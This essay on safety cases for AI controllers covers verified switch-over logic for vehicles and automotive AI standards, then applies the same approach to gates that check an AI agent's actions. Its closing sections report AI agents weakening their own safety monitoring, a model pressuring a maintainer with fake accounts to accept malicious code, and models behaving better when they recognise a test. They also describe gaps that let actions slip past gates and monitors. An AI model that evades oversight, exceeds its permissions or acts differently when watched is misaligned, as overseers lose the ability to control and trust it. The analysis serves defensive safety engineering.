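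An estimate of what verification achieves can reasonably leave out wrong requirements, but the safety case has to count them somewhere, for example in *C*. They may be the largest item for an AI controller, and they include the premise that a driving-strategy unit will report its own misjudgements.

### The tests that remain

A proof about the monitor does nothing to establish how often the AI controller fails. That figure has to come mainly from tests. If the true failure probability is *p*, the chance of *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the probability is below *p*, a developer needs enough tests to bring this chance down to 0.05, which takes about 3/*p* of them:

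| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |

Supporting a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests if none fail and about 47,000 if one does. The tests must also be independent and cover situations in the same proportions as real use, so twenty camera frames of one pedestrian count as one test at most. Littlewood and Rushby consider such testing feasible down to about one in 10,000. Rushby cites a calculation that testing to aviation's requirement of one failure in a billion hours could take 114,000 years.

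Road testing reaches its limit sooner because dangerous encounters are rare. Krook and colleagues assume one pedestrian encounter per 1,000 hours on urban roads at 50 km/h, so 30,000 encounters would take 30 million hours. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would need about eight years. Developers therefore have to stage most encounters in simulators or on test tracks, and show that these resemble real ones.

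A proof helps most by reducing the number of tests needed. To show directly that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 failure-free tests. With a verified second channel whose probability of imperfection is at most 0.01, about 3,000 such tests of the AI controller would be enough. But this holds only if shared causes make both channels fail on far fewer than one demand in 100,000, and showing that could easily take more tests than the proof saved.

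Retraining the AI controller changes its failure rate, so the developer has to repeat at least some of the 3,000 tests even if the proof still applies.

### Confidence in the whole safety case

Several research groups want to go further and calculate confidence in a complete safety case. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, give every claim and piece of evidence three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With 98 successful tests and no failures, for example, belief is 0.98 and uncertainty 0.02. They also give each step in the argument numbers for how well the evidence supports the claim. The rules of subjective logic then combine all these numbers into a result for the main claim.

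In the worked example, three pieces of evidence have beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and each step of the argument has a belief of 0.95. The main claim then has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. If all the evidence were beyond doubt, belief would rise only to 0.86, because some doubt about the steps would remain, as it would even with a flawless proof.

One claim in the example has no evidence, but this doesn't lower the result, because the analysts treated the claim as extra support for something that other evidence already supported. If they had treated it as necessary, belief in the main claim would have dropped sharply. A developer who classified "the sensors detect every pedestrian" as extra support could therefore hide a missing premise and still report a respectable number.

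Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their rules for combining evidence mostly assume independent sources, which is often untrue in practice, for instance when several measurements use the same data set. They also report that few practitioners have adopted such methods. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) extends the approach to confidence that changes while a system is in use.

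*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) favours Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers must establish that the argument is sound before they attach probabilities. Its simplest calculation adds up the doubts about the parts of the argument and gives only a rough figure for the whole. This order is sensible because the calculation would not reveal a missing premise.

The other common objection is the effort required. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated how long three methods would take for a safety case with about 350 elements. Their own method, Certus, would take 13 hours, one that uses Bayesian networks would take 14, and one that uses Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability, would take 26. In the worst case, Certus would need more than 10,000 decisions.

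These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that each judgement about a piece of evidence takes five minutes, a figure that Diemert and Weber say they chose by intuition. Such judgements account for about 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. The third method takes twice as long mainly because it requires two judgements per piece of evidence, at five minutes each. Five minutes may be enough to confirm that somebody has signed a document, but an assessor who had to assign a number to BMW's model-checking result would first need to read the properties, the simplifications and the tool tests, which would take days.

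## What standards for AI in vehicles and machinery accept

Standards committees have been extending functional safety to AI in the past few years. Their documents for cars and machinery allow a conventional, verified safeguard around an AI controller, but the developer has to argue how much risk the safeguard removes. That argument largely determines how much evidence the AI controller itself still needs.

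### Machine learning under ISO 26262

In 2017, Rick Salay, Rodrigo Queiroz and Krzysztof Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo analysed how well ISO 26262 fits machine learning. The standard expects developers to specify what a component must do and then verify that it meets the specification. But developers train a pedestrian detector on examples because nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like, and no set of examples is complete.

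Many of the software methods in Part 6 also assume that a person wrote the program. Control-flow analysis, for example, reveals little about a neural network that puts every image through the same sequence of multiplications. End-to-end learning also conflicts with the standard's assumption that engineers can divide a system into parts and give each part its own requirements.

Switch-over logic avoids these difficulties because it is ordinary code. Developers could therefore avoid placing safety requirements on the AI component or find other evidence that the component meets them. The newer documents cover both approaches.

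### AI-controlled equipment in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The clearest recognition of switch-over designs is in ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI for all industries. Its scope includes using non-AI safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, using AI inside safety functions, and using AI to develop them.

TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no requirements, so a company can cite it in support of its design but can't claim to comply with it. ISO/IEC also notes that mature functional-safety standards don't deal with AI and that some forbid it. For a machine that falls under a standard that forbids AI, a safeguard without AI may be the only option.

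ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), the final draft of the report, classifies AI by usage level. Applied to a driverless shuttle, the levels might look like this:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | It is part of a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically. | A network decides when to trigger the emergency brake. |
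| A2 | It is part of a safety-related system but can't make such decisions. | A network diagnoses faults in the brake's sensors. |
| B1 and B2 | Engineers use it only during development. | A tool helps to write the brake software. |
| C | It is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly. | A network drives, and a conventional emergency brake stands by. |
| D | It is not part of a safety function and, because of sufficient separation and control of its behaviour, can't affect one. | A network on an isolated computer answers passengers' questions. |

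The draft's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The AI controller of a switch-over design fits that example, even though a developer might argue for level D because the controller can't interfere with the switch. Suppose the emergency brake fails on one demand in 100. If the network drives the shuttle into danger once in 10,000 hours, a collision follows about once in a million hours. If a retrained network does so once in 1,000 hours, collisions become ten times as frequent with the same brake.

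*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) shows how a developer might apply level D. It describes an AI system that helps operators judge where leaking gas will spread, alongside an independent emergency shutdown with conventional logic. The shutdown doesn't need the AI, though both can use the same inputs. Level D still seems lenient, because an operator who trusts a wrong forecast might respond late and leave more for the shutdown to do.

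TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers technology that developers can build and review under existing functional-safety standards. Class II covers technology for which those standards aren't enough but additional methods can make up the difference. For Class III, nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods. A large driving network clearly isn't in Class I. If developers keep it out of the safety function, they don't have to show that it belongs in Class II, provided that the safeguard can work without the network.

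### The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO and IEC are turning this material into a three-part technical specification covering requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, a joint working group of AI and functional-safety specialists is writing it. The scope of Part 1, as given in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, again includes non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI. Developers are to use it alongside their industry's functional-safety standard, so it will not replace ISO 26262 or IEC 61508.

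Part 1 should matter more to assessors than TR 5469 does, because it will give them requirements to check a design against. DIN, the German standards body, began its project for Part 1 in February 2025. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project page for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

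### The assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800

The main document for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a publicly available specification from December 2024. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies. According to the document, AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document therefore concentrates on principles for a "project-specific assurance argument".

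Clause 8 covers the context of this argument, the categories of evidence, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative arguments, and the evaluation of the result. Clause 10 covers architectural and development measures, and an annex gives examples. ISO says the document adapts architectural redundancy patterns from TR 5469 to road vehicles.

The specification does contain binding requirements. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example published by the British standards body BSI, sets out many of them. Several bear directly on a switch-over design:

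- Developers must define sufficient measures to reduce the risk from the AI component's errors. The measures can be architectural, part of the development process, or both.
- They must support the effectiveness of the chosen combination with an argument.
- They must justify the claim that the chosen AI technology can fulfil its safety requirements.
- They must report to the vehicle-level team any conditions in which the AI system falls short.
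- They must still follow ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and ordinary systematic faults.

A verified switch-over can be one of the architectural measures, and its proof can support the argument that the measure is effective. But the measure has to reduce the risk from the AI component's errors, so BMW's model-checking result would not be enough on its own. The argument must also cover how well the monitor detects those errors.

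The requirements Hawkins lists set no maximum miss rate or minimum number of tests. This gives developers useful freedom, but two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether the same evidence is enough.

ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the existing standards don't achieve this for Level 3 systems, which let the driver look away from the road. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard and risk analysis to those same standards, so a developer needs another method, such as calculating a permitted failure probability per encounter, as Krook and colleagues do.

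### What BSI's stop-sign detector has to show

Hawkins applies the specification to a network that detects stop signs, the same example Paterson and colleagues use for AMLAS. The case covers one pass through development, which a real project would repeat several times.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements | The network must detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames and place them within 1.2 metres of their true position. |
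| Requirement on the model | Its mean average precision must be at least 0.90, including in rain, fog, glare and darkness and for damaged or partly hidden signs. |
| Data | About 52,000 images from German roads show 43 classes of sign. Developers remove signs that Britain doesn't use and add synthetic images where real ones are scarce, for example in heavy rain. |
| Training | A log records each design choice and the reason for it. Developers train many candidate models and select the one with the best trade-off between missed and false detections. |
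| Verification | People outside the development team assemble separate data with extra difficult cases. Tests and formal analysis show how much simulated haze the model tolerates. |

ISO/PAS 8800 keeps some ISO 26262 methods. Developers must still derive test cases with methods from Part 6, such as analysing requirements and testing boundary values, and every test needs a pass/fail criterion. The training data and the log provide evidence that a written specification would provide for ordinary software. One annex covers the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, and another covers how to identify software units within a neural network. This is a considerable change since the analysis by Salay and his colleagues.

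The weakest step is the one from the safety requirements to the figure of 0.90. Average precision is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the share of signs found). A detector that draws accurate boxes and makes no false detections, but finds the sign in only 90 per cent of frames, scores 0.90. It meets the requirement on the model but fails the safety requirement of 95 per cent.

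Hawkins says that developers must justify the threshold. For the sign's position, he wants them to show that any error that violates the precision requirement also violates the 1.2-metre limit. A safety case needs the converse, that any error beyond 1.2 metres makes the model fail its test. Otherwise the model could pass while placing signs more than 1.2 metres from their true position.

The chosen model keeps its precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the scale used in the tests. Hawkins wants it to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, so the safety case would also have to relate that scale to what drivers can see. If the model doesn't perform well enough in denser fog, developers can restrict the vehicle to lighter fog. The vehicle then needs to detect when the fog becomes too dense, and a switch-over design might provide a way to do this.

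The case mentions such a mechanism only briefly. Software that prepares the camera images could reject those that are too dark or noisy, and a rejection could put the vehicle into a safe state. This software would need the same evidence as any other monitor.

### When the AI controller has no ASIL

ASIL decomposition can give the AI controller a QM grade if the switch-over path achieves the safety goal by itself. Even with that grade, ISO/PAS 8800 still covers the controller if it affects how often the safeguard must act. The guidance is for AI that might receive safety requirements, which ISO says includes usage level C as well as levels A1 and A2, and such a controller fits level C.

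In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), engineers at Qualcomm, reject the assumption that QM components need no safety analysis. They examine a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If the system misperceives a similar nearby road as the motorway, it offers hands-free driving where it can't drive safely. Under ISO 26262, they rate this hazard QM, partly because such situations are rare. ISO 21448 doesn't allow exposure to lower the rating this way. It requires an assessment of the remaining risk because people could be hurt and might not be able to avoid the harm. If the assessment finds too much risk from the AI component, ISO/PAS 8800 applies.

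Their QM grade comes from the hazard analysis, whereas an AI controller's comes from decomposition. A developer could therefore object that a sufficient safeguard already prevents the harm, but that objection holds only if the safeguard catches the AI controller's functional insufficiencies as well as its malfunctions.

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) state the condition more exactly in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*. A monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the component it watches. If it can't, some of the safety requirements still apply to that component.

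Their example is a neural network that estimates how full a car battery is. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging and, in the worst case, a runaway rise in temperature. A conventional monitor checks the voltage and temperature and can block the estimate. ISO 26262 covers the monitor, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network. The monitor handles only some failure modes, so the network still needs its own evidence, for instance about estimates that stay stuck at a plausible value.

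To show what that evidence might look like, Skoglund and colleagues fixed individual bits of the network's inputs at 0 or 1. Faults in the voltage readings caused the largest errors. When they fixed bits at 0, the temperature readings changed most but had the least effect on the estimate. Engineers who looked only at the size of an input error would therefore have misjudged its importance. Skoglund and colleagues leave tests of the monitor's effectiveness to future work, so their example shows how to divide the evidence but does not establish that the division is safe.

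Whether the AI controller can be rated QM depends mostly on whether the monitor can miss hazards. If the monitor can miss pedestrians, the safety case has to limit how often the AI controller drives towards them.

Abbaspour and colleagues derive sample requirements for detecting whether the car is on a suitable road. The detector must be right at least 99 per cent of the time, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and update its confidence at least five times a second. If it classifies the road at that rate, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99 per cent accuracy would permit 1,800 errors. The limit of one false classification is therefore the requirement that matters. They present the list as a proof of concept, but an assessor could easily be reassured by seeing "99 per cent" in a safety case.

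### Automated driving and other industries

ISO/TS 5083, which *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) lists as a 2025 publication, covers the design, verification and validation of complete automated driving systems. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems, so a verified switch-over needs the same kind of project-specific argument under ISO/TS 5083. The American standard UL 4600 also centres on a safety case. It lists topics that the developer must address, including machine learning, but doesn't prescribe a design. A proof about switch-over logic is admissible under UL 4600, but an assessor can still ask for evidence about perception, the fallback controller and the roads the vehicle will use.

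Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, recommend ISO/PAS 8800 as an interim solution in fields such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power, because little of its content is specific to cars. Their reasoning is plausible for its rules on data and arguments, but a machine builder would need other sources for the hazard analysis, which ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to standards for road vehicles.

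### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation has a standard written for switch-over designs, ASTM F3269. The 2017 version covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems more generally. It describes how to put limits on a complex function that developers can't assure in the usual way. Assurance then rests mainly on the monitor, the switch-over logic and the fallback controller. NASA has also studied run-time assurance as an alternative to the usual development process for aircraft software.

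F3269 comes closer than any of the car documents to accepting a verified safeguard in place of evidence about the AI controller. It suits hazards that an aircraft can monitor with conventional instruments, such as leaving its permitted airspace or flying too low. A car maker could borrow its structure, but would have to support the premise about perception separately.

### The third edition of ISO 26262

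The next edition of ISO 26262 may bring some of this into the main standard. UL Solutions' *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) reported that the new edition would adapt Part 6 to machine learning. Drafting is still at an early stage. The comment period for the second working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* closed on 3 March 2026, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* has reached the same stage.

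The expected publication date has moved back. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024) gave the end of 2027 as likely. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) expects only a draft international standard by then, with publication in the second quarter of 2028. Omnex, a training company, also lists gaps that the committees should close, including run-time assurance and the validation of machine learning. Part 6 has attracted the most comments, about 300.

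The draft of Part 9 keeps ASIL decomposition and the analysis of dependent failures. It still covers hazards caused by malfunctions and excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems. So even after 2028, a developer will probably need ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 to deal with an AI controller that misjudges a scene even though no component has failed.

Two other projects could make ISO/PAS 8800 easier to apply. The first is a technical report of worked examples, started in June 2026 and listed in DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. The second, led by China and the United States, is a new international standard with numerical targets for AI in cars, according to 王 (2026) in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*.

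Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, told the outlet that autonomous driving must not exceed a failure rate of one incident in 10,000 operating hours. Developers would divide this allowance among the AI subsystems. Krook and colleagues allow only one pedestrian impact above 40 km/h in a billion hours. A car at Li's limit could meet that target only if no more than about one incident in 100,000 ended in such an impact. The new standard could give assessors a failure rate to check, but they would still need evidence of how often the safeguard prevents an AI failure from injuring someone.

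## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models and agents

A language model acts by writing text, and an agent built on one also runs commands and calls other programs. Developers can put a small deterministic program, called a gate, between the agent and the systems it acts on. The gate checks each action the agent proposes, then allows it, blocks it, refers it to a person or stops the agent. It does much the same job as switch-over logic in a vehicle, and because it is small, engineers can prove properties of it.

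| Part of a vehicle | Counterpart for an agent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI controller | The language model that proposes actions | After a refusal, it can try something else. |
| Switch-over logic | The gate | It rules on single actions and seldom takes over the whole task. |
| Monitor | Rules about each action, sometimes with a second AI model | Many harmful actions look exactly like harmless ones. |
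| Fallback controller | A person, or simply a stop | No simpler controller can finish the task. |
| Recoverable region | Limits on money, data and access | People have to choose the limits, because no law of motion supplies them. |

Stopping is usually safer for an agent than for a car on a motorway, but not always. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database can leave customers unable to use either copy.

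### A gate on payments

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. The gate permits a payment without human approval only if it passes three checks:

- The amount is at most £500.
- The recipient's account is on a list that the agent can't edit.
- The day's total of such payments, including this one, is at most £2,000.

Any other payment goes to a person. In the notation of BMW's properties, engineers would prove:

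```
G ( payment without human approval
      -> amount <= 500 and recipient on list and day's total <= 2000 )
```

The last part needs a short proof by induction. The total starts each day at zero, and the gate permits a payment only if the new total stays within the limit, so no payment can push the total over the limit. The company can therefore lose at most £2,000 a day through unapproved payments, whichever model it uses and however badly the model behaves. Without the daily limit, an agent could make forty payments of £500 and still pass the other two checks.

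Even this gate is easy to get wrong. If the total is £1,600 and two requests for £400 arrive together, software that checks both before recording either will let the total reach £2,400. A formal model that handles one request at a time would miss this fault, much as BMW's synchronised model could miss faults that depend on which unit runs first.

The safety case also assumes that the list of recipients can be trusted. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) accepts an address as a known contact if it has already appeared in a field such as "from", "sender" or "email". A stranger could presumably satisfy this rule by sending the user a message first. The same study identifies destructive actions by words in a tool's name, such as "delete", "wipe" or "purge", so a tool called "overwrite_file" would not count as destructive. If an attack's final action fits none of the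 study's classes, the check can't trigger, and the study rightly counts the case as a miss. A gate that blocks every unrecognised action would catch these cases but cause more interruptions.

Other harms can occur even if the gate works perfectly. The agent might pay a listed supplier £450 for goods that never arrived, pay one invoice twice, or copy a customer's medical details into the payment reference. Further rules could catch some of these, such as by matching each payment to a delivery record. But someone would then have to verify the delivery records, which the agent may be writing itself.

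### Gates for agents that run commands

Payments are easy to check because each request states an amount and a recipient. A coding agent's commands are much harder, since one short command can start a script that does almost anything. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a gate for such agents that works in three steps:

1. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system and holds back any network requests.
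2. It infers from the program's calls to the operating system what the command did, such as copying a file or uploading one.
3. It checks these actions against a policy. If the policy permits them, the gate makes the changes real and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards everything.

In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, so a rule that checks each command on its own would have to allow both or block both. Tether gives every file a label. When the agent copies the inventory over the report, the report takes on the inventory's "sensitive" label, so the gate blocks the second upload. Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in the proof assistant Lean, so a policy's author can prove, for instance, that the agent never accesses the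 network after reading a sensitive file.

Across two benchmarks, 344 runs included an attack, and Tether blocked every attack within its scope. It also wrongly blocked 2.3 per cent of the harmless runs on one benchmark and 5 per cent on the other. At the higher rate, a company that runs 1,000 harmless tasks a day would have fifty interruptions a day.

The proofs begin only after the second step. Sistla and colleagues tested the inference from system calls with large numbers of generated inputs but did not prove it correct. They also assume that the operating system, the tracing software and the network proxy work correctly, and they do not consider escapes from the sandbox. If a script reads one file and then writes another, they assume that the contents may have passed between them. This cautious assumption produces some false alarms but avoids missing transfers, which is preferable in a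 safety case.

A gate also needs rules that a program can check, whereas companies write their policies in ordinary language. *NOMOS* (2026) uses a language model once, to translate a policy into rules that a deterministic program then applies. Each decision took about 3 microseconds on average, whereas a language model that checked the conversations directly ran 347 times in 250 simulations. The translation is the weak point. From an airline's policy, a small local model produced ten rules and a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) produced fourteen. The agent's success rate was about the same with either set, but that comparison is unlikely to expose a rule missing from both, so somebody still has to compare the rules with the policy.

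### The case for guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) makes a much more ambitious proposal, that AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. The world model must cover every future effect that bears on the specification, but it needn't describe the whole world, so a ledger is enough for the payment gate.

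Such a guarantee is attractive because it can hold without anyone understanding the AI model. Developers can't yet confirm that a model is honest, but if the gate limits withdrawals to £2,000 a day, a deceptive model can take no more from a bank account than an honest one. A more capable model doesn't weaken the proof either, though it may well make last year's behavioural tests inadequate. Many of the worst harms also require a physical step or a privileged account at some point, such as opening a valve, ordering chemicals or using an administrator's password, and engineers can put a gate there.

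An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 supports this view. During a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. A gate that blocked all contact with outside sites would have stopped the attack without anyone having to judge the model's intentions.

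Laboratories are probably the most favourable setting for formally verifying switch-over logic. *Safe-SDL* (2026) describes safeguards for self-driving laboratories, where an AI model plans experiments and robots carry them out. The robots have a short list of possible actions, and instruments measure most of the temperatures, pressures and positions that matter.

The framework expresses each limit as a function *h* that is positive while the laboratory is safe. For a reactor that must stay below 100 °C, *h* could be 100 minus the temperature. A control barrier function restricts how fast *h* may fall:

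*dh*/*dt* ≥ −*γh*

With *γ* at 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise by at most 1 degree per minute at 90 °C and 0.1 degrees per minute at 99 °C, so it never crosses the limit. If the AI model's command would break this condition, the controller substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

A rule based on temperature alone would act too late for a reaction that produces its own heat, because the catalyst cannot be removed once it is added. The framework therefore simulates each command before it runs. In one case, the AI planner proposed adding all the catalyst at once. The simulation predicted a spike to 300 °C, more than the cooling could handle, so the safety kernel, the small trusted part of the software, rejected the command. The planner then proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passed the check.

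Physical devices can add protection that needs no software. A rupture disk relieves excess pressure even if every computer has failed. Some processes, such as a heating technique that passes 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, happen too fast for human judgement, so only automatic safeguards are practical.

Even here, *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that the verified code is typically a small fraction of the total and that sensor drivers often get only conventional tests. Past incidents usually resulted from a badly specified operational design domain, missing sensors or poor checks on the AI model's procedures. In one, a mass spectrometer couldn't distinguish the intended product from a by-product with the same mass-to-charge ratio, and the system continued with the wrong substance. The experiment failed, but with other chemicals the outcome might have been worse.

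### Harm that a gate can't observe

A specification can refer only to what the gate can observe, and a lot of harm depends on things it can't, such as the reader's intentions and circumstances. The same explanation of how a toxin works may help a medical student or a poisoner, and advice that is sensible for one reader can be ruinous for another. In a car, by contrast, the gate can observe the distance to an obstacle, which is closely tied to the harm that the safety case is about. Sistla and colleagues concede that, for coding agents, some attacks are purely semantic and break no rule about files or networks, and that no formal safeguard can stop them without making the agent less useful.

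The world model is just as serious a problem. A ledger can support a claim about spending because the claim is narrow. To support the claim that an agent's emails won't lead to serious harm, the model would have to cover what people do after reading them, and nobody has a model that does this. A cautious model that allows for every possible reaction wouldn't help, because almost any email might then lead to serious harm and the gate would have to block it. Dalrymple and colleagues are right that a world model needn't be complete, but that helps only where there are few relevant effects.

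Unlike a random fault, an agent may also search for gaps. In the laboratory, the planner produced a safer plan after a refusal. The same ability to replan could lead an agent with a harmful goal to an action that the rules don't cover. Suppose a gate misses 1 per cent of harmful actions in tests. An agent that tries fifty different harmful actions, each with that chance of being missed, has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

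An AI agent that searches for flaws in its monitor undermines Littlewood and Rushby's bound, which multiplies the agent's failure rate by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. The multiplication assumes that a flaw in the monitor doesn't make the agent fail more often, which may be false for such an agent. An assessor can then safely claim only that the probability of a failure getting past the monitor is no higher than the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If that probability is 0.01, the bound stays at 0.01 however rarely the agent has failed.

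The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) is a statement of research priorities to which more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries contributed. It lists AI-written code, the software around a model and containment measures among the things that formal verification can address, but concludes that current methods can't provide strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier models. It also describes verifiable world models as "challenging to construct", even ones that only represent physical laws.

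The document cites Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics that a controller generally needs at least as much complexity as the system it controls. Taken literally, this would rule out a small gate for a large model. The payment gate avoids this problem by limiting the agent to a few actions, which leaves much less to control. But companies buy general-purpose agents because they can do many things, and each added tool gives the gate more to cover. A developer can therefore defend a claim about what an agent can spend, delete or upload far more easily than a claim that it will do no harm.

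### Frontier safety cases and established practice

Some AI companies have included safety cases in their policies for frontier models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare the published work on these cases with practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries, and find that this work has adopted the term "safety case" more than the method those industries use.

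Their main complaint is that frontier safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model, whereas an established safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test aircraft didn't crash. A frontier safety case often argues that a model is safe because the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find it.

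They also find evidence used in place of argument. One published template cites evidence for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" without explaining why that evidence is enough. Counting harm only above billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths also makes it unclear whether a badly specified goal is a hazard before losses reach that scale.

Feakins and colleagues see a parallel between ASILs and the safety levels that AI companies set for themselves, and suggest that comparable industry standards would help. The parallel is limited because ASILs come from a shared standard, while each AI company writes its own levels. They also doubt that formal methods can cope with general-purpose neural networks, given long-standing doubts about whether these methods are practical for much more modest software. This concern is about verifying the network itself, so it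 does not apply to a proof about a gate.

The outline by Feakins and colleagues covers two hazards: deception by the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, the argument is divided into controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. This is a better structure, and a gate would fit well among the deployment controls. But AI developers don't yet know which training decisions reliably prevent deception, whereas car makers know roughly which design decisions make brakes reliable. Feakins and colleagues mention work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method cut scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Such figures come from tests, so they are useful only if the model behaves the same way outside them.

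### Agents that can reach their monitors

ISO 26262 defines freedom from interference in terms of faults. An agent can also disable a safeguard while doing ordinary work competently, if it has permission to edit the safeguard's software or settings. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

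A memory protection unit doesn't solve this, because the agent uses access that somebody gave it. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for the AI evaluator METR, recommends treating an agent's transcripts and other outputs as untrusted input, and the systems that record and display them as security-critical infrastructure. Rein adds that today's models still seem fairly bad at hiding what they have done. This helps investigators, but a safety case shouldn't assume that the next model will be equally bad at it.

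The payment gate can get most of its independence from being the only component that holds the bank credentials, because an agent that disables the gate then can't pay anyone. An assessor would then want a list of every account and permission the agent has, and tests in which another agent tries as hard as it can to make a payment that bypasses the gate. The gate's program, its rules and the list of recipients should be stored where the agent can't change them, even when the agent's job is to maintain the company's software.

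Independence is harder to show for the AI monitors that developers use to catch what fixed rules miss. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier agent to review another's actions and reasoning. If both come from the same company, they may share training data and therefore blind spots, like the two networks that miss the same pedestrian. The monitor also reads text that the other agent wrote, which might contain instructions or excuses that mislead it, a risk that doesn't arise when a lidar detects a lamp post.

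### Tests that the model recognises

A driving network's output depends on its sensor data, so developers can test it in a realistic enough simulator instead of on the road. A language model may also detect signs that it is being tested. In 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

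*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, behaving the same way whether or not the model recognises one. A safety case needs evaluation invariance. Using interpretability tools, Anthropic found signs in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice by the model, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. However, cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in what direction, the behaviour changed.

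A small experiment suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illicit shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a statement that the environment measured agents' behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same statement made almost no difference (57 against 53 per cent). peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single artificial task. But if a model misbehaved five times as often in use as in tests, 3,000 failure-free tests would support a failure rate in use of one in 200 instead of one in 1,000.

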